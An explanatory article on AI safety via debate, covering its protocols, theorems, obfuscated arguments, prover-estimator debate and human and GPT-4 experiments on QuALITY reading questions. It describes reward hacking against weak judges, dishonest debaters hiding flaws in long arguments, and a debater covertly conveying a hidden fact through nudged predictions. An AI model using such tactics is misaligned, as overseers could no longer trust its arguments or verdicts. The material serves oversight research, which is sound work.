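# Debate between language models: does it produce more reliable judgements, and is it worth the communication it costs?

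## What is a debate between language models, and what is it for?

A debate between language models is a procedure for deciding whether an answer is right. Two models (programs that have learned from large amounts of text to write and answer questions) argue for and against the answer, and a judge reads the argument and rules for one side. The judge may be a person or another model, and usually knows less than the debaters. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Since 2023 researchers have also used the word more loosely, for methods in which several models read one another's answers, revise their own and then usually vote.

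### The supervision problem

Developers shape a model's behaviour largely through feedback. The model writes an answer, someone scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. When people supply the scores, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It works as long as the scorer can tell a good answer from a bad one.

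Irving and colleagues sorted tasks by how hard they are for people to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. They cannot perform others but can recognise when they are done well; Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot doing a backflip. It is harder still to judge answers with flaws too subtle for a person to find unaided, such as a mistaken step deep in a long proof. Someone who scores those answers will reward whatever looks right. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the scorers cannot distinguish true from false, training teaches a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

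Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Julian Michael asks, "How do you supervise a system to successfully perform a task that you can't?" Debate is one of several proposed solutions. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues for a different one, but still calls debate the leading protocol.

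Using a model to do the scoring does not remove the difficulty. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, a model's verdicts serve as the training reward. The approach goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), which aimed in part to use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes the most direct version, which takes rewards straight from an off-the-shelf language model during training. Such a judge is cheap to run and scores without fatigue, but it makes systematic errors, and a model under training tends to learn to exploit them. This is called reward hacking, where the model learns to score well with the judge without doing the task any better. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, point out that the problem worsens when the judge is weaker than the model it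 scores, which is the situation scalable oversight addresses.

Debate gives a model an opponent but does not make the judge any stronger. Irving and colleagues explain the idea with the board game Go. An amateur cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human player, is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can show the best countermove, the first copy can answer it, and so on to the end of the game, when anybody can count the score. Debate tries to do the same with arguments, on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This assumption was mostly untested in 2018. Language models were too weak to argue, so Irving and colleagues offered conceptual arguments and a toy experiment with images.

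### How a debate runs

In judged debate, the version with a separate judge who gives the verdict, most experiments with language models follow roughly this sequence:

1. Both debaters receive a question, usually with two candidate answers, one of them correct.
2. Each debater takes a position.
3. Each makes an opening statement.
4. Each reads the other's statement and writes a rebuttal. One turn by each participant makes a round, and there may be several more.
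5. The judge reads the transcript, meaning the full text of the debate, and picks an answer.
6. If the researchers are training the debaters, the verdict becomes their reward, and whatever one side gains the other loses.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran debates of three rounds and limited each argument to 150 words. At the start of a round, each debater got a prompt with the rules, its assigned answer and the transcript so far. It could reason in a private scratchpad before writing its argument.

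Suppose a town council wants to know whether a forty-page inspection report recommends closing a bridge. The judge is a council member who has not read the report, but both debaters have. Debater A argues that it does recommend closure, and quotes the words "the north span should not carry traffic". Debater B, writing at the same time, argues that the report recommends only a weight limit, and quotes "a limit of 7.5 tonnes will suffice until the repairs". In the second round, A replies that the weight limit applies only to the south span. B replies that A left out the start of the quoted sentence, which reads in full "The 2009 survey concluded that the north span should not carry traffic", so it reports an old finding and recommends nothing.

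The judge rules for B because A has lost its only evidence for closure, and one sentence was enough to show this. In training, B would receive a reward of 1 and A a reward of 0. The verdict could still be wrong if, for example, the report endorses the 2009 survey a page later. In that case, A needed a third round to point this out, or should have quoted the report better in the first.

### Choices that differ between studies

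Experiments on "debate" can differ too much for their results to be compared directly, and one important difference is who picks the sides. In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may both give the same one, so neither has to lie. For experiments, Irving and colleagues assigned one debater to be honest and the other to lie, reasoning that if the honest side beats every liar, honesty is the winning strategy. Most later studies also assign sides, but developers have tuned current models to be truthful, which can conflict with arguing an assigned side. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) worried that two such models would end up arguing the same position in different words, so they required each to keep to a line of reasoning that fits its side.

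Other researchers give debaters more choice over which side to argue. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) includes an "open debate" in which one debater argues for the answer it would have given anyway and the other must oppose it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer writes its own solution and a critic decides whether to agree or disagree. Because the critic is free to agree, it is closer to a checker than to an advocate, and the judge has more reason to take its objections seriously.

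Turns can be simultaneous or alternating. With simultaneous turns, each debater sees the other's arguments from earlier rounds but not the current one. With alternating turns, the second speaker can answer the first at once, and the last argument of the debate goes unanswered. Carro and colleagues chose simultaneous turns because they feared that judges would favour whoever spoke second. Michael and colleagues, whose debaters were mainly people from a university debating team, used simultaneous openings and alternating turns after that. They also showed the judge each round's speeches only once both were finished, because the dishonest debater often took longer to write and the judge might have noticed the delay.

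Some judges only read the debate, while others take part in it. In Michael and colleagues' protocol, the judge comments and asks questions every round, states a probability for each answer, and decides when to stop. Each extra round slightly reduces the judge's own score. Khan and colleagues ran both kinds of debate and called the one with questions "interactive debate". Bowman, in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, would let the judge withhold a confident verdict when neither side has made a compelling case.

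The last choice concerns evidence, and it matters most under information asymmetry, where the debaters can read material that the judge cannot. Irving and colleagues observed that debate is useless in this setting if the debaters can fake what they reveal. For example, two people cannot usefully argue over a coin toss that the judge never sees. Khan and colleagues therefore gave debaters a tool that marks a quotation as verified if it exactly matches the source text, and they told judges to trust only verified quotations. Michael and colleagues highlighted certified quotations in yellow and limited them so that, on average, one round could reveal at most 1.8% of the story. Verification proves only that the words occur in the text, so a debater can still quote them unfairly, as A's quotation about the bridge shows. In mathematics or programming tasks, the judge can usually see everything the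 debaters see, so the gap between judge and debaters is one of skill.

### Judged debate and multi-agent debate

The looser family of methods is called multi-agent debate. Several models read one another's answers and revise over a number of rounds, then a vote or summary gives the result, usually without a judge. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), Du and colleagues have copies of a model (mostly three) answer independently. Each copy then sees the others' answers and revises its own, mostly for two rounds, with the aim of reaching a common answer. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023), Liang and colleagues have two debaters argue "tit for tat" in a fixed order. A third model decides after each round whether a correct solution has emerged and, if the rounds run out, extracts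 a final answer.

Liang's method is a borderline case because its third model is a kind of judge. Elasky and colleagues still class it with the multi-agent methods, which fits its purpose. The prompts give the debaters the objective of finding the correct answer, and the method does not require the judge to be weaker than the debaters.

People often mistakenly cite research on multi-agent debate and research on judged debate as evidence for each other. If multi-agent debate raises accuracy, the reason may be that models improve one another's answers, or only that several attempts are better than one. Either way, the result is little evidence about whether a weak judge can detect a strong model's errors, because no model in the group has an incentive to defend a false answer. Similarly, judged debate could work as supervision but be a poor way to get the best answer from equally able models.

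### Debate while answering and debate as training

Judged debate has two uses, which require computation at different stages. One is to hold a debate on each incoming question and treat the judge's verdict as the answer, so every answer takes a full debate to produce.

Debate can also be used for training, which is the use its inventors had in mind. The model learns from the verdicts to give answers that would withstand an opponent's criticism. After training, it can answer alone, and Irving and colleagues note that the debate can then stop once the debaters have stated their answers. For the training itself, where human judges would be too expensive, they suggest training a second model to predict human verdicts.

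In a 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues used a judge's verdicts as training rewards. A single model plays two roles under different prompts. As proposer it solves a mathematics problem, and as critic it comments on the solution. In one variant the proposer also writes a rebuttal. A weaker model, which does not change during training, then judges the exchange eight times. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is the remaining share. If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The rewards don't depend on the correct answers, which the researchers use only to measure whether the judge is being fooled.

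Most experiments, though, have used ordinary models prompted to debate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that this is a proxy, because the theoretical guarantees cover only debaters that have been fully trained on the judge's verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) distinguishes how to check that a model computes what we cannot from how to train it to do so, and argues that earlier work ignored the training question.

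### What researchers compare debate with

An accuracy figure for debate means little without a baseline. The simplest baseline is direct answering, in which the judge sees the question and the candidate answers and decides alone. Debate helps only if it makes the judge more accurate than this.

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which a single model or person argues for an answer without an opponent and the judge asks questions. The answer is assigned at random, so it is wrong half the time. They doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge would get as much text per round as in a debate. If A had been the council's consultant, the judge would have seen a genuine quotation about the north span and might never have learned how the sentence began. Consultancy is much like ordinary use of a chatbot, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes,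 because the user typically reviews one model's answer and can question it. But an ordinary chatbot is not instructed to defend a wrong answer half the time, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 study that this probably makes consultancy easy to beat. Open consultancy, in which the model chooses the answer it argues for, is a fairer test.

The natural comparison for multi-agent debate is self-consistency. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) have one model solve the same problem many times independently and take the most common final answer. Their main experiments used 40 samples per question. Because the model produces each sample without access to the others, comparing debate with self-consistency shows whether exchanging answers adds anything beyond repetition. The method requires answers that a program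 can match, so it suits arithmetic better than essays.

Such comparisons are fair only if each method has the same budget, usually measured in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads or writes at each step. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at roughly three-quarters of an English word, so a 150-word argument is about 200 tokens. Providers can charge different rates for the tokens a model reads and those it writes, and hidden reasoning counts as writing. A model's context window is all the text it can refer to while producing a response, including the response itself. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company's current models have room for up to a million tokens, so a debate of a few thousand words fits easily. Debate is expensive because a debater rereads the whole transcript before each new turn, so by the third round the user has paid for the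 opening statements several times. A comparison at a matched budget allows every method the same number of tokens, or the same amount of computation, including this rereading.

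## Why should an argument between two models expose errors to a weaker judge?

The case for debate rests on the conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question for each setting. The intuition is that a liar must keep every later statement consistent with the lie and with whatever the judge can check, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. They tried this informally with people. Two players saw a photograph of a cat or a dog that was hidden from the judge, and each could reveal a single pixel. If the honest player says that a spot is the cat's green eye, the liar has to explain it away, perhaps as a blade of grass in front of a dog. The honest player can reply that grass would continue above or below the spot. Players who knew the game found it extremely hard to lie, though Irving and colleagues left a formal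 test for later.

Debate is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so a debater benefits from exposing an opponent's mistake and loses by ignoring it. Irving and colleagues advise against rewarding both debaters whenever both seem honest, because nobody has an independent measure of honesty, and two debaters could agree on the same plausible lie and both be rewarded. They hope instead that zero-sum training leads to an equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing strategy, and that both debaters there tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

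Such a debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument. In an example from "AI safety via debate", Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that the express service takes only two weeks. They don't discuss other considerations, such as the beaches. Bob attacks Alice's answer where he thinks it is weakest, so if it survives, the judge has some reason to trust the parts that nobody discussed. This also means that a debater can win by refuting one of the opponent's points, whereas speakers in competitive debating lose marks for every point they leave unanswered.

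### Ten rounds to check 1,024 numbers

Suppose Alice says that the 1,024 numbers in a list add up to 51,300, when the true total is 51,200. The judge can add two numbers and look up one entry in the list, but has no time to add up the whole list. Bob has added up the list and disputes Alice's total.

Alice must now give a subtotal for each half of the list, and the judge checks that her two subtotals add up to 51,300. The real ones add up to 51,200, so at least one of hers is false. Say she correctly gives 25,000 for the first 512 numbers but gives 26,300 for the rest, where the true subtotal is 26,200. Bob disputes the second half. Alice then gives a subtotal for each of its two blocks of 256, and Bob again disputes a false one. They keep halving the disputed block until, after ten rounds, it contains only the 777th number, which Alice has claimed is 163. The judge looks it up, finds 63,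 and rules for Bob.

Alice can put the error in any one number or spread it over several, but she cannot remove it, because her two subtotals at every split must add up to a false figure. If her total had been right and she had given true subtotals throughout, Bob would have had no false subtotal to point to, and the final look-up would have confirmed Alice's figure.

The judge has done ten additions and one look-up instead of 1,023 additions. The theory requires several rounds because each round halves the list: the judge would still have had 512 numbers to add after one round, and 128 after three. A list of a million numbers needs only 20 rounds. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below a very large limit. The judge adds and subtracts along the way, then tests whether a single number is prime.

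Real arguments can narrow in the same way, though they rarely split into neat halves. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate over a large change to a program. The reviewing model says that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The coding model defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to an outside library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version, so the judge now has to check only a version number.

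In both examples the critic can locate the error. Bob could name the false half because he had added up the list. Several of the objections below concern cases in which the critic can't make a similar check.

### Cross-examination

Alice could also write out her whole calculation, giving the running total after each of the 1,024 numbers. Bob then points to line 777, where the total goes up by 163 although the 777th number is 63. The judge reads that line and the one before it, looks up the number and does one addition. This takes one round instead of ten, and the judge reads almost none of the transcript, but Alice has to write all of it.

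*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) calls this debate with cross-examination. The judge and the debaters can question separate copies of either debater, and the copies cannot communicate. A dishonest debater therefore can't adjust line 776 to suit a question about line 777, because the copy that answers doesn't know what the judge has asked the others. This is easy to arrange with a language model by asking the same model again with the earlier messages removed from its context.

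The technique also deals with vagueness. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe debates between people in which the dishonest side made an ambiguous statement and later claimed whichever meaning suited it. Their solution is to save a copy of a debating model each time it makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which does not know what part of the argument the debate has since moved to. A dishonest debater must then either settle the details in advance, which gives the opponent specific claims to attack, or risk contradicting itself in front of the judge.

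### The PSPACE theorem

To find out how far a weak judge could get in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Computer scientists usually treat such algorithms as feasible to run.

Working alone, such a judge can answer the questions in the class P. If a model may also hand it a solution to check, it can handle the class NP, whose problems may be hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to verify, as with a completed sudoku. Now add an opponent. Alice makes a statement *x*, Bob makes a reply *y*, and the judge *H* reads the question *q* together with both. Alice can be sure of winning if

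∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

which reads: there is some statement *x* such that, for every reply *y*, the judge rules for her. Each further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for every", and brings harder questions within reach. If the number of exchanges may itself grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can decide everything in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves, and simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps.

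The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal debate gives the right answer. Debate is optimal only if each debater always makes the best possible move, and the proof puts no limit on the computation this takes. The judge must also apply its rule without error. Irving and colleagues say that these results are only analogies, and that they don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They also found that the halving method can fail for processes that involve chance. Alice could choose the outcome of every random event so that each step looks plausible but the end result is very improbable, and Bob would have no single false step to name.

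### The experiment with handwritten digits

The one experiment that Irving and colleagues reported in 2018 used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier trained to recognise a digit from four or six of its non-black pixels, chosen at random. Both players saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns showing the judge a pixel of their choice, which they could not misreport. A search program with full access to the judge played both sides, trying 10,000 continuations before each move, so the result approximates very strong play.

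| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy, random pixels | Debate, liar may change its answer | Debate, liar names its digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Most of the gain depends on making the liar name a digit before the first pixel is revealed. Otherwise it can switch to whichever wrong digit fits the revealed pixels. Like Alice's subtotals, the named digit commits the liar to a claim it must defend. The test was also strict on the honest player, who had to beat all nine wrong digits for an image to count as correct. Many of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that the rules caused this, because an honest player could not reveal the black spot that would have ruled out an 8.

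The pixel experiment is decent evidence that a fixed judge does better with pixels picked by two opponents than with pixels picked at random. It is weak evidence about debates in words, because a pixel, unlike a statement, cannot be false or misleadingly phrased, and because language models do not get to search through a judge's possible verdicts before they argue.

### When honesty takes too much computation

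The 2018 theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computation, and the honest one may need it. Adding up a list takes little computation, but for the hardest problems in PSPACE, working out which half of an argument is false can take exponentially many steps. A liar can simply make up the false half. If honesty requires that much more computation than lying, training will not favour it.

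Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed their 2023 protocols to remove this imbalance. They prove that if solving a problem directly takes *T* steps, the honest debater can win in roughly *T* log *T* steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The human judge answers a constant number of questions, however large *T* is. They call this doubly-efficient debate because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. One version is the cross-examination protocol above. In another, which is closer to the halving game, Alice states what the computation looked like at its midpoint, Bob picks a half, and they repeat this until a single step remains.

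They also allow for human judges who disagree with one another. Suppose a model is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. For each study, Alice predicts what fraction of human raters would call it flawed, say three-quarters. If Bob thinks this is wrong, he stops the debate, the raters vote on that one study, and Alice wins if their vote is close enough to her prediction. If Bob doesn't object, the study is marked as flawed at random, with the probability Alice predicted. Each debater supplies a random number and the protocol combines the two to make this choice, so neither side can steer the result. This closes the gap Irving and colleagues had found with random processes. However, the theorem requires that small errors in the individual predictions do not add up to a large change in the final answer. The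 number of human judgements grows with the square of the answer's sensitivity to these errors.

What the honest debater can do still depends on *T*, the number of steps in a version that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about this work, explains why *T* may be far too large. A model may have learned shortcuts that answer a question in a few steps, none of which a person could assess. In the worst case, spelling out those shortcuts in checkable steps could take a text about as long as everything the model read in training. No model can write that much for every answer, so the debaters would have to return to exploring a small part of a huge argument, as in the halving game. Bob would again have to know which part to choose.

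### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano ran debates on physics questions with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal flaw that was very hard to locate. Both debaters might know the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which few of the argument's many steps were false.

A simplified version concerns the product of two huge primes. A quick test proves that this number has factors, but no fast method is known for finding them on an ordinary computer. Alice claims that it has none. She splits her claim into two parts, that no factor lies below some number *X* and that none lies above it. Bob knows that at least one part is false, but he would have to start factoring the number to say which. If he guesses, Alice splits that part again, and the judge almost certainly ends up checking a range that contains no factor.

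Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work in practice, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They are more worried by how general the method is. To defend a wrong answer, a debater picks a relevant claim that is about 50% likely to be true, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats this many times. Unless the answer was true after all, the debater ends up with enough false but plausible claims to prove almost anything.

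An honest argument can look the same as a flawed one. One honest argument about a physics problem had around 30 claims when less than half of it was written out, and an error in any of many places could have undermined it. A dishonest critic can say that such an argument must contain a mistake somewhere, which is also what an honest critic says of a flawed argument. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument in which any step that someone checks is probably fine.

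Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computation, a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify with it. This removes much of the promise of the PSPACE theorem. Experts are often right to be confident for reasons they could never explain step by step to a layperson, and this kind of debate would not let the layperson rely on that confidence.

### Letting the critic be unsure

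In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. Alice then chooses which part to examine next. In every round, the protocol compares Bob's probability for a claim with the one implied by his new probabilities for its parts. It rewards Alice for any mismatch only if she correctly predicted its direction. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

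Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that one is false but he doesn't know which, and gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate for it was off by only ten percentage points. After a second split of the same kind, it is off by about one percentage point. Alice therefore gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw that she cannot find herself.

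The disadvantage is that Bob can also attack an honest prover's sound argument by saying that every part of it is slightly doubtful. How much this matters depends on the argument's stability, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it. A step in an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. For example, if a claim about a drug depends on whether most published studies support it, and two-thirds of them do, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. That is a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. In a proof with a hundred necessary steps, a 1% chance of error in each can be enough to make it certain that one of them is false, so ρ is 100.

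The theorem shows that an honest Alice wins if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable. It also shows that an honest Bob can keep Alice from gaining by dishonesty, on average over many questions, whether or not her argument is stable. So when the only available argument for a true answer is unstable, the protocol rejects the answer, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as the safe way to fail. Most mathematical arguments are unstable in this sense, so for mathematics they suggest asking for proofs that a computer can check, and using debate for claims that depend on messier evidence.

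The result warrants caution. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem caused by a mistaken definition of stability. The bound on Bob's computation also contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each split. The protocol saves much work only when *q* is well above ρ, but the factor grows quickly with *q*, from 64 for two subclaims to about a billion for ten. The proof also shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but it relies on a procedure that nobody can run, because it needs the true answers at every step. Training might still find such a strategy, and a later section describes attempts to find one this way.

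### Checking a random part

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice states which of her subclaims are true, and Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in them, using the same quantity ρ. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks one of the subclaims at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

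Suppose a claim is true if most of the papers in a field support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as supporting it do not, so checking one of them at random has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing an error. If she says instead that 50 papers out of 99 support it, a single miscounted paper would reverse the conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under these rules, he can win by objecting that her argument is too delicate.

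Over *d* levels of argument, Bob catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρ^*d*. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, there are 970,299 claims three levels down. If ρ is 4, one debate catches a false claim at least one time in 64, and about 300 debates would catch it 99% of the time. Bob has to understand how the argument fits together, but he doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

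This improves on prover-estimator debate because the guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. But Li and colleagues also prove that if a protocol can only put questions to human judgement, without any access to how people reach their answers, it needs on the order of ρ^*d* of those questions. In the example of the list of 1,024 numbers, both subtotals have to be right at each split, so ρ is 2, and over ten levels ρ^*d* comes to 1,024. If Bob has not added up the list, he can do no better, in order of magnitude, than check every number, because the saving in the original example came entirely from what he knew.

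### A correct verdict from a slanted transcript

All of these results concern the verdict. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (September 2026), Holland, Zhu and Xue point out that a debater can usually win a true case in many ways, and may choose among them for reasons of its own. A model arguing correctly that a bridge is unsafe could select evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge would then reach the right verdict on safety, but also form a view about the cause, which nobody debated.

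In the version of doubly-efficient debate where Alice predicts how raters would vote, she can convey a hidden fact through her predictions. The judge has to tolerate small errors, so Alice can nudge each prediction slightly up if the fact is true and slightly down if it is false. Small enough nudges barely affect her chance of winning, but the total information they carry grows in proportion to the number of rounds and to the square of the nudge's size.

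The effect is tiny in the mathematical model. With the constants in the theorem, a nudge is sure to go unpunished only if it is smaller than 1/2,400, so conveying one yes-or-no fact would take about six million rounds. The measure also counts whatever an observer could in principle extract from the transcript, whether or not the judge notices it or comes to believe anything false. But a debater that writes sentences has much more freedom than one that reports a number, and the bridge example needs only a few well-chosen facts. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge a run of predictions that all lean the same way. This cuts the nudging debater's chance of winning to below 1% once the nudges are large enough to show up over the run. However, it requires more work from the judge and addresses only this way of slanting a transcript.

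### What current models satisfy

Some of the assumptions are easy to meet. Developers can run independent copies of a model, and two copies of the same model are evenly matched. If Alice were much stronger than Bob, she could tell lies that he could not refute. No model has the unlimited computation that the 2018 theorem assumes. Doubly-efficient debate needs less, but its debaters must predict human judgement very accurately on any question that comes up, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate AI systems. Stability depends more on the argument than on the model. It is plausible for a survey of many studies but not for a long chain of deductions, and the papers that rely on it did not measure it in debates between language models.

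The theorems also treat human judgement as the standard of truth, so although they allow for random disagreement between raters, they do not protect against mistakes that most people make in the same way. A later section examines how often judges of debates make such mistakes.

The theorems describe debaters who already play well. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* instead studies debaters in training, who begin without knowing how the judge decides and learn only from verdicts. In some of its mathematical examples, two opposed debaters never learn to give correct answers, while two cooperating ones learn after a fixed number of mistakes. Each wrong verdict can also cause many extra mistakes, whereas in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each attempt, a few wrong labels cause only roughly as many extra mistakes. A judge who is right most of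 the time may therefore still train a model that is often wrong.

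## Does debate help when only the debaters can see the evidence?

Most early experiments on debate in ordinary language used a reading test called QuALITY and hid the text from the judge. Once the debaters were good enough, judges answered far more questions correctly than they could have alone. But the debaters also gave the judges quotations from the text, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the arguing.

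### Questions about a story the judge has not read

QuALITY ("Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!") is a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Debate researchers mostly use its science-fiction stories, which are about 5,000 words long and come from Project Gutenberg. People who had read a story wrote questions about it, and other readers answered them, some with unlimited time and some after 45 seconds with the text. For debates, researchers keep the questions that careful readers get right and hurried readers mostly get wrong. They also cut the four answers to two, the correct one and the wrong one that readers found most tempting.

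The debaters can read the whole story, while the judge sees only the question, the two answers, and whatever the debaters write or quote. The missing text represents the knowledge that an expert has and a layperson lacks. Researchers can score the judge's verdicts because the correct answer is known. Fiction works well here because general knowledge doesn't help the judge. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge started within five percentage points of 50% confidence in either answer.

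*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes an example that asks for the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. The correct answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both debaters quote the ship's line "My masters will be displeased with me if you arrive in a damaged condition". One argues that only bounty hunters would insist on undamaged captives, and the other replies that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove that they are absent, but the first debater has read the story too and would surely quote a mention of them if there were one.

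### Two null results

Parrish and colleagues first tested a single turn of debate, in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022). They hired 14 experienced writers, who argued for right and wrong answers in up to 500 characters and attached one to three short quotations. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question and could look at the story during that time, so the text was only partly hidden.

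The quotations helped the judges answer correctly, but adding the arguments did not help further. On the largest group of questions, about half of the total, the judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and the quotations, and 71.7% when the arguments were added to both. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions.

One possible reason was that the writers had not responded to each other's arguments. For the two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues had new writers attack the existing arguments. They kept the better half of a pool of 32 judges, who again had access to the story, had up to five minutes per judgement, and could decline to answer. The judges were right 74.8% of the time with quotations alone and 72.2% when they also saw arguments and counter-arguments, not a significant difference. When the scoring gave them more reason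 to abstain if unsure, the figures were 66.7% and 64.7%.

### Skilled human debaters

Michael and colleagues, also at New York University, gave the judge no access to the story and let the debate run until the judge chose to stop. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from the university's debating team, served as both debaters and judges. When people argued, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, in which the adviser has no opponent. If debate made no difference, a gap this large would occur about one time in 25. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

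When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, they deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of all mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

With GPT-4 in place of people, debate did no better than consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time when two copies of GPT-4 debated and 80% when one copy acted as a consultant. GPT-4 was poor at both roles. In debates, 35% of the material it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. As a dishonest consultant, it was so unconvincing that judges were right more often (87%) than when it was honest (74%).

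Michael and colleagues suggest several reasons why they found a benefit and Parrish and colleagues did not. In their own study, debaters always had to expect another reply, and judges could ask questions but could not skim the story instead of following the argument. Parrish and colleagues also tested whether arguments add anything to quotations, while Michael and colleagues tested whether an opponent adds anything to a lone adviser, so both results can be true. The 2023 comparison by Michael and colleagues was not perfectly controlled, because the consultancies began months after the debates and the group of participants changed in the meantime.

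### Debates between language models

The study by Khan and colleagues did the most to revive interest in debate, because it found a clear benefit when language models were the debaters. In the main experiment, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument. Another copy of the model, which had not seen the story and was prompted much like the judge, picked the most persuasive draft. Khan and colleagues limited the three-round debates and the consultancies to 900 words. Twenty-one people made 953 judgements on 47 questions under the different methods.

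The human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the figures were 76% after a debate, 54% after a consultancy and 48% with only the question and answers. A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between GPT-4-Turbo's score without help and the score with the full text.

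| Study | Debaters | Judges | Rounds | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | People | 194 people, 90 seconds with the story | 1 | 73.3% (quotations only) | 71.7% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | 16 people, 5 minutes with the story | 2 | 74.8% (quotations only) | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | People, from a group of 19 | 2.7 on average | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
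| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People, from the same group | 3.8 on average | 80% (consultancy) | 78% |
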